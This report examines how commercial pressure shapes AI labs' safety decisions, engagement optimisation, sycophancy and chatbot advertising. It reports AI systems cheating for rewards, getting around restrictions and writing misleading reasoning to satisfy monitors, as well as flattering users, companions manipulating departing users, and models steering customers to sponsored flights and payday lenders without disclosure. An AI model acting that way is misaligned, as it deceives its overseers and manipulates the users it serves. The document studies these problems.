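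OpenAI has changed its rules more than once since the summer. In August it announced that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). At about the same time, it began rewriting the framework. It had good reasons to do so after the Hugging Face incident, but because a valuable model was approaching one of the limits, OpenAI should expect people to check whether the new limits are lower or higher.

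The requirements OpenAI described in November look stricter than its earlier practice. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before customers get it. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for the next step. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. It acknowledges that the requirements slow releases.

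OpenAI has already accepted some delay. After the research model got onto the internet in September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. If the halt postponed a successful model by the same amount, it would have cost nearly $0.4 billion, based on the earlier estimate of $1 billion a month. A month later, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions came before the company told staff to treat revenue as the north star, and it is too early to know whether the new goal will make such decisions rarer.

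All of these delays lasted weeks or months, and most followed an accident or an alarming test result. They show that both companies will postpone a launch when they can see a danger, but not whether a company would wait when testers have found nothing and want more time to look. Commercial pressure could do the most unnoticed damage in that situation.

### What staff fear

Spending on safety staff is harder to trace than spending on chips. Epoch AI tried to break down Anthropic's costs but could not separate pay from other expenses, let alone isolate the pay of safety staff. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from employees who complain or leave. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His accusation reflects how serious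 he thought the danger was, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had taken people or money away from safety work.

Axios reported much wider unease on 24 November, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees questioned whether the strongest unreleased models were too powerful for the public. Some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

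The sources worried that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for rewards and get around restrictions. They also worried that the most advanced internal models increasingly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations that seemed designed to satisfy human monitors. One researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

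If they are right, giving testers another month would only partly help. Testers who read a model's reasoning need it to show accurately how the model reached its answer, and they could repeat the same test for weeks without discovering that it doesn't. They would need better methods, and developing those requires research staff and compute long before anyone sets a launch date. A company could then keep every promise about testing time and still release a dangerous model because it had spent too little on safety research a year earlier.

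Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect customers, but not necessarily anyone else, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The company would also be paying for a model that earned nothing directly, although the model could still speed up its research. Another idea was to offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. That would bring in some money and resemble OpenAI's plan to build some products first for customers who can pay for a new capability.

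Anthropic's spokesperson answered that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases "even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both companies have held models back, which makes these answers somewhat credible. But the answers are about the timing of releases. IBTimes UK found no response from executives to the more specific fear that they would put profits first.

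## User engagement and how chatbots behave

Pressure to grow can make a chatbot less safe even if the company doesn't shorten any tests. When several versions of a model pass, the obvious choice for release is the one that users like best or return to most often, which is sometimes also the one that flatters them most.

### From user ratings to a model's manner

An engagement metric measures how often or how long people use a product. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times article reconstructs events from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters the move was controversial because some colleagues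 didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

A company compares versions of a chatbot by running an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. It can then give everyone the version that performs best and use people's reactions to train the next version.

Meta has described this process in unusual detail. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one, and the team used these choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. The scores imply that annotators will prefer reply A to reply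 B with a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%. If a compliment adds 0.2 points, the reply with the compliment would win about 55% of comparisons, a difference an annotator would hardly notice. But training makes higher-scoring replies more likely in every conversation, so a slight preference for compliments among annotators can lead the model to give them regularly.

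Meta also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as whether they would send another message within ten minutes. It used these predictions, along with the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, to select replies for training. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The characters also got much better at following instructions. A seven-day test can't show whether people are better off for chatting more.

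### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the second of OpenAI's two accounts of a flawed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It describes how the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

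The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but its release process didn't test for it. Managers therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. They released it, and OpenAI says they did so because users had reacted positively.

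The GPT‑4o update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides praising people, it encouraged their doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

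Four employees told the newspaper that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH, a detail that neither account states plainly. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users and did too much to keep them talking, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests, but what the employees said makes the launch look less like an oversight.

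This is one of the best-documented cases of a growth measure outweighing a concern about a model's behavior. But the measure was usage rather than revenue, and nobody has produced a record showing that a sales target or a rival's launch influenced the decision.

Withdrawing HH solved only part of the problem, because the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in math, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, and it's unclear from these cases how much the flattery contributed. The next default model, GPT-5, validated users less and challenged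 delusions more. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

### Models trained to win an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't show what training on approval does by itself. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this more directly with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o checked the results for false or misleading claims.

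The table gives the results of the second method:

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
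| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but in one pitch a trained model claimed that a watch had a silicone case when the product description didn't mention the material. They also looked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior. Across all their measures, harm increased in nine cases out of ten.

Misleading messages remained uncommon, though. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but about 95% of the posts still passed the check after training. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading while winning hardly any more customers, so some of the damage may come from the extra training itself rather than from learning what sells. El and Zou then showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms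 that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character. Most earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four rounds of messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye.

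When users said goodbye, PolyBuzz responded with emotional manipulation in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit), never used emotional manipulation. This suggests that companies can avoid it, but one app is weak evidence for comparing business models. The other companies may not have planned the manipulation. Users write many of the characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous lover may object to a goodbye without any instruction from the company.

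The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell, after which everyone was free to leave. The chatbot's reply depended on the group:

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
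| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed out of curiosity or to argue, and enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many remained polite. In a later experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive.

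That backlash gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics. However, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, and only about 4% of those in the sample who answered that hint reacted negatively. A company that looked only at extra messages and complaints would probably conclude that this was its best reply.

### Why users choose flattery

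Companies find flattery harder to resist than manipulative goodbyes, because users like being flattered, while manipulative goodbyes hold people who want to leave. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models approved of what users had done 49% more often. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time, even though the forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.

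In the most realistic experiment in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who got a less agreeable one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test based on ratings or return visits would therefore have favored the chatbot that made people less willing to repair their relationships. The experiment measured people's intentions, though, not whether they apologized later.

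In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day, either a sycophantic one that supported their views or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people.

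When 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, far more than the third expected by chance. Those who did mostly said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to value objective advice.

In an extra study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This makes it less certain that flattery damages people's judgment of others as well as inflating their opinion of themselves, though it doesn't directly contradict the findings of Cheng's team, who asked different questions.

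Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. They gave it different standing instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions over several turns. Its accuracy was 59.6% without special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 8.7% when told to agree with users at almost any cost. In a test about language research, the model shared the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to prioritize accuracy. Larger models may score differently, but sycophancy persisted after GPT-4o.

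Naveed and Fain then had about 400 people use these versions to discuss policy or improve emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. But they rated the extra-flattering versions no higher than the one without instructions, and their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. With only around 50 people per version in each task, the study could easily have missed small differences. Still, the results suggest that a company would gain little in ratings by adding flattery to a modern chatbot, but could lose some by removing the flattery it already has. A few sentences of instructions made the model much more accurate, so the main obstacle to using them may be commercial.

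### Companions, teenagers and erotica

For some products, attachment is a large part of what customers pay for. OpenAI saw this in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using its technology. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they depended on their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI employees thought the arrangement was too risky, while others argued that adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

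Emotional attachment and long conversations go together in chat logs too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined very heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. People who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring up love or consciousness. But a company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations could unintentionally teach it to express romantic interest or claim sentience.

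Minors may find it harder to keep their distance from chatbots, and nearly a third of American teenagers say they have had serious conversations with an AI instead of a person. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with stricter limits on topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. It is also not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Elgan argues that OpenAI could give adults the same protection but chooses not to because the harmful features are profitable. The launch shows that the company can build such limits, but some, such as hours when a parent blocks access, would make little sense for adults. Two months later eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust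 (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*).

OpenAI nearly reversed its ban on erotica. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults could soon have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and the company planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch to work on other priorities, then shelved it indefinitely later that month. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that employees worried about unhealthy attachment and about minors seeing sexual content. Investors thought the business would gain too little to justify the risk. Engineers had also struggled to train models on material that earlier safety training had taught the models to avoid.

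In *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, Thubron connects the decision on adult mode with a broader move toward products for businesses. OpenAI later dismissed an executive who had opposed the feature. The company says the reason was a discrimination allegation, which she denies, and not her opposition. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

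OpenAI's decision to drop its planned adult mode is weak evidence that the company will give up money for users' well-being. Its staff had serious safety objections, but by then there were also commercial reasons to drop the plan. A feature with the same risks and a much larger market would be a better test.

### What "healthy engagement" measures

OpenAI has responded to such criticism by saying that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the New York Times that ChatGPT should help people reach their goals, and that the company tracks whether users return because this shows the chatbot is useful. Meta would struggle to defend its characters in the same way, since its researchers openly chose engagement as their goal.

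Data on time spent is consistent with OpenAI's reply. The average daily user spent 25.2 minutes in ChatGPT in early March 2026 and 20.6 minutes in mid-May, a fall of 18.3%, according to figures from the analytics firm Apptopia in Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*. But the fall is weak evidence of what the company intended, because time spent can drop for many reasons, including faster answers and better rivals.

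OpenAI's messages to its own staff are more informative. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", warned of intense competition and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A person who opens ChatGPT for one minute counts as much toward this goal as one who stays for five hours, so Wong's reply is accurate in a narrow sense. But a count of daily users includes both people who return because the last answer was useful and people who return because they have grown dependent on the chatbot.

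A better measure would distinguish these reasons. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction would help if people came to regret flattering advice. The three-week experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, because participants continued to find the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it, even as they became less satisfied with other people. A survey about the chatbot alone would not have detected that decline.

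Mental health products face the same difficulty. *SAGE* (2026) describes how developers repeatedly adjusted Ash, a mental health chatbot, using the share of users who return the next day as their main measure. They argue that returns are easy to record, whereas many people don't complete clinical questionnaires, and that a chatbot can't help people who stop using it. They also cite evidence that Ash's more active users improve more on a standard depression questionnaire.

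That is a reasonable defense, but people who feel better may also be more willing to continue. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT found the opposite pattern in a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. Together, the two results show that return visits don't reliably indicate whether a chatbot is helping its users.

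### Revenue in place of weekly users

As Mint reported, OpenAI now puts time-discounted revenue ahead of weekly active users. This should reduce the pressure to encourage attachment in some users. A lonely free user who chats for hours every night counts as much as any other weekly active user but brings in little money. Long conversations with subscribers who are sure to renew also add no revenue. Prioritizing revenue also gives managers a reason to move staff from companionship to business software, which is apparently part of what happened to adult mode.

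But the incentive to make people fond of the chatbot remains, because subscribers have to renew every month. Suppose 4% of those who pay $20 a month cancel each month. At the earlier example's discount rate of 30% a year, a new subscriber is worth about $329 in future sales. If a warmer and more flattering manner lowered cancellations to 3%, that would rise by 19%, to about $392. OpenAI would then gain most from attachment among paying users, and it could sell them more of it through companions or premium personalities.

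Engineers could also keep using the same ratings and A/B tests. A change in tone may take months to affect revenue, while thumbs-up ratings and return visits arrive within days. A product team that has to show results in six months will therefore probably use them to predict renewals. For users who don't pay, the result depends largely on advertising, which earns more when people spend more time with the chatbot.

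## Advertising in chatbots

Advertising is OpenAI's main way of earning money from people who use ChatGPT for free. It rewards the company for longer conversations and for conversations that lead to a purchase. OpenAI says that the ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers. How easily the company can keep that promise depends on how the ads work and how much money it expects from them.

### How an ad reaches a user

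OpenAI shows ads only on ChatGPT's free and Go plans. It doesn't show them to accounts that it believes belong to people under 18, based on the age they gave and how they use the chatbot. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the usual format as a single labeled ad below an answer. OpenAI is also testing multi-image ads that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture.

According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a separate language model uses the whole conversation to work out what a ChatGPT user wants and runs an auction among advertisers. Advertisers tell OpenAI in advance which kinds of conversation suit their products and the most they will pay. The system then ranks the ads by a mix of relevance and price. If the user allows personalization, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and the ads they have clicked or hidden.

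OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can also pay for views, or have the system look for likely buyers. OpenAI tells them how many people saw the ad, clicked on it and bought something, but does not give them names or conversations. An advertiser who targets a narrow topic could still guess what a visitor had been discussing before clicking. When it began testing ads, OpenAI promised guardrails against very narrow targeting.

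OpenAI does not allow ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, and it does not accept political ads. Free users can turn ads off, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI set out its main promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026): ads would not influence answers, the company would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The technical design partly supports the first promise, because the model that writes the answers has no access to an ad unless a user shares it.

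### From "last resort" to $3 billion a year

Two years before ads arrived in ChatGPT, Altman called them a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reports that he had also warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on vacation. By October 2025 he was telling an interviewer that he liked Instagram's ads, according to Growl's marketing blog post *ChatGPT ads are coming*.

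OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began a pilot with American adults on 9 February. At first, a small group of advertisers had to spend at least $50,000 and paid by the number of views. On 5 May, OpenAI began letting businesses buy ads directly through a website and pay by the click, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). It dropped the minimum spend at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform*.

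The run rate of ChatGPT's advertising business reached $100 million within two months of launch and $1 billion by 31 August, when OpenAI published *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, the platform had more than 100,000 advertisers, five times as many as in late August, and ads were available in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Hindustan Times reported that the run rate had reached $3 billion by early December.

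### What the forecast requires

OpenAI has told investors that it expects ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The 2030 figure is more than a third of the $280 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected from all its products that year.

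OpenAI will probably miss the first target. If the run rate rose steadily between the published figures and stays at $3 billion through December, ads will bring in about $1 billion in 2026. In August, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026) called the goal nearly impossible. To reach $11 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to average nearly four times its December pace.

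The forecast for 2030 assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which makes it possible to compare how much each user has to bring in:

| | Ad revenue a year | Weekly users | Ad revenue per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate in August 2026 | $1 billion | Over 1 billion | Under $1 |
| Run rate in early December 2026 | $3 billion | About 1.2 billion | About $2.50 |
| Forecast for 2030 | $100 billion | 2.75 billion | About $36 |

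Finding more users would close very little of this gap. At August's revenue per user, 2.75 billion people would bring in less than $3 billion a year. To close the gap at $4 a click, the average user would have to click on nine ads a year in 2030, while August's rate was about one click a year for every four users. Users would actually need to click more often than that, because advertisers usually pay less per click in poorer countries.

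EMARKETER, a research firm, expects all chatbot advertising in the United States to be worth only $5.41 billion in 2030. If so, OpenAI would have to earn almost 95% of its target abroad. Another EMARKETER projection, reported by Digiday, is much more optimistic. Revenue per question would rise from 0.2 cents in 2026 to 4.1 cents in 2030, and annual revenue per user from $3.50 to $60. These figures imply about 1,750 questions per user a year in 2026 and 1,460 in 2030, so all the growth in revenue per user would come from earning more on each question.

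Some ways of raising ad revenue don't harm users. When more advertisers compete for the same space, the price of a click rises even if the number of ads stays the same. Better matching can also help both users and the company, since people click more on ads for things they want.

Other ways have downsides for users. Advertisers will pay more if they can track who bought something after a click, and if the system chooses ads using months of personal conversations, but both reduce privacy. OpenAI could also show more ads or put them in more prominent places. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people compared versions of the same answers with an ad before, early in, late in or after the text. They generally disliked the positions where the ad was easiest to notice, and a "sponsored" label shifted their preference toward the end. OpenAI's usual format is therefore close to what people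 prefer, and the company would probably have to annoy users to get more attention for its advertisers.

Allowing ads in more sensitive conversations would let OpenAI sell them in valuable markets such as medicine and loans, where a bad recommendation can also do the most harm. OpenAI could also earn more from longer conversations, or from a chatbot that brings up shopping more often. These changes could happen without any advertiser influencing an answer. If OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT and released the one that earned more from ads, the model could gradually become more commercial even though it never processed an ad. This would break OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for helpfulness, but outsiders would find it hard to prove.

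### The dispute over free access

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years helping OpenAI decide how to build and price its models, resigned on the day the pilot began. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) reports that she compared the company with Facebook in a New York Times essay, and notes that Facebook had also promised its early users control over their data. Hitzig worried that using what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs to sell things could lead to manipulation, though she did not object to all advertising. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her main objection as distrust of OpenAI's ability to keep its own rules.

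Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of ads and of product placements that users had not asked for. It argued that if a user had trouble sleeping, an assistant with ads would have a reason to look for something to sell as well as for the cause. Anthropic also argued that even ads separate from the answers would reward the company for keeping people in the app, and that advertising tends to spread once it becomes part of revenue targets.

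Anthropic's promise not to run ads in Claude costs it relatively little. The company earns most of its money from businesses, and free access to Claude cost at most about 4% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also left open the possibility of running ads later, saying it would explain its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision. Its example therefore does not show that OpenAI could serve a billion free users without ads.

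OpenAI argues that ads let people who can't or won't pay use a better chatbot with fewer limits. At $3 billion a year, ad revenue would cover about a fifth of the $14.1 billion that Sacra projected for OpenAI's 2026 inference costs, which include the cost of serving paying customers. Hitzig accepted that shutting people out would also be harmful, and wanted OpenAI to find a way to fund access without risking the manipulation of users.

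### When ads improve free service

In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) use an economic model to examine OpenAI's argument. In the model, one company sells a chatbot to people who differ in how much they value good answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company chooses the quality, amount of advertising and price of each plan. Better answers take more compute but also make the ads beside them more valuable. Ads make the service less useful, for instance because people trust it less or hold back private details that would have improved the advice.

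Without ads, the company may offer nothing useful to people with a low valuation, even if they would pay a little. A good cheap plan would tempt customers away from the expensive one, so the company would have to lower the price of the expensive plan to keep them. After subtracting this loss, the value to the company of better answers for a person with valuation θ is proportional to

θ − (1 − F(θ)) ÷ f(θ)

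Here F(θ) is the share of people whose valuation is θ or lower, and f(θ) measures how many people are close to θ. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below one half. A company whose only revenue came from subscriptions would then serve only the people with valuations in the upper half.

Ad revenue can make it profitable to serve some people whom subscriptions alone would not make profitable to serve. But when a company offers plans with few ads alongside an ad-free plan, people on the plans with few ads get worse answers than they would if the company relied only on subscriptions. Ads reduce what these people would pay for better answers by more than better answers add to ad revenue. Because the plans with few ads are less attractive, the company can also charge more for its ad-free plan without improving it.

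For ChatGPT, this would mean that some free users gain while Go and Plus subscribers lose. But the comparison makes advertising look better than it is, because ChatGPT already had a free plan before it had ads. Free users benefit only if OpenAI spends some of the ad revenue on better models or higher limits for them. It has a reason to do so if better answers bring in more ad revenue, but it also has large compute bills and research to pay for. The model leaves out competitors, too. Unhappy Go users can switch to Gemini, which should limit how much worse OpenAI can make the service.

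Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users as a group than either a ban or no limit. A ban removes the income that pays for free service, while unlimited ads make that service worse. They also find that cheaper compute can lead a company to show fewer ads and still earn more from them, because each ad accompanies a better answer. OpenAI's ad revenue could therefore grow without making the service worse for users, but the model does not show whether this could account for much of the growth from under $1 to $36 per user.

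### How the rules have changed so far

OpenAI has kept its promise that ads do not influence answers on the books, but it has loosened some of the rules around it. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), if several ads suited a conversation, the pilot would show the most relevant one first. Advertisers' bids now also affect the ranking. The original rules kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics", including health. The current rules refer to sensitive topics and personal health, and some health and financial companies can advertise if they meet strict criteria. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, without explaining what that meant.

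These changes fit Anthropic's warning that advertising tends to spread, although most new ad businesses would probably add auctions and formats as they grew. None of the changes lets advertisers alter answers. OpenAI's priorities are a more serious concern. In August it called protecting users' trust the "North Star" of its ad business. In December Brockman used the same term for time-discounted revenue for the company as a whole, so the advertising team now has to serve both goals.

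OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Digiday cites an analysis by the research firm Pulsar in which public sentiment about the ads rose from −17.9% at launch to 49.3% by mid-April. Marketers and business people were among the most enthusiastic, so the increase may not reflect how ordinary users feel.

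OpenAI is running pilots in which the outside firms DoubleVerify and IAS check that ads don't appear in unsuitable conversations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. Users have no comparable independent check on whether answers favor advertisers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that ad labels don't solve this problem, because people cannot see how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers.

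### What models do when told to favor a sponsor

Experiments can show what might happen if a company let sponsors influence its chatbot's answers, though they are not evidence that ChatGPT does this. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight booking site. The models' standing instructions encouraged but did not require them to favor certain airlines that paid the site a commission. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and level of reasoning, and picked the sponsors at random.

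Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, they did so for 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The researchers also varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and described each model's choices with the formula

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

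The parameter α measures a model's general tendency to favor sponsors, β the weight it gives to the customer's cost, and γ the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models had a fairly strong general tendency to favor sponsors and took some account of the customer's cost, but the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. Even a mild instruction to favor a sponsor was therefore enough to change the advice, whether the commission was large or small.

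In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the alternative, on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases and left out the price in 21%.

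In the most worrying test, a person in financial trouble asked for advice. The models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. All but one of the models suggested these lenders at least 60% of the time.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship of an alternative flight | Suggested a payday lender |
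|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
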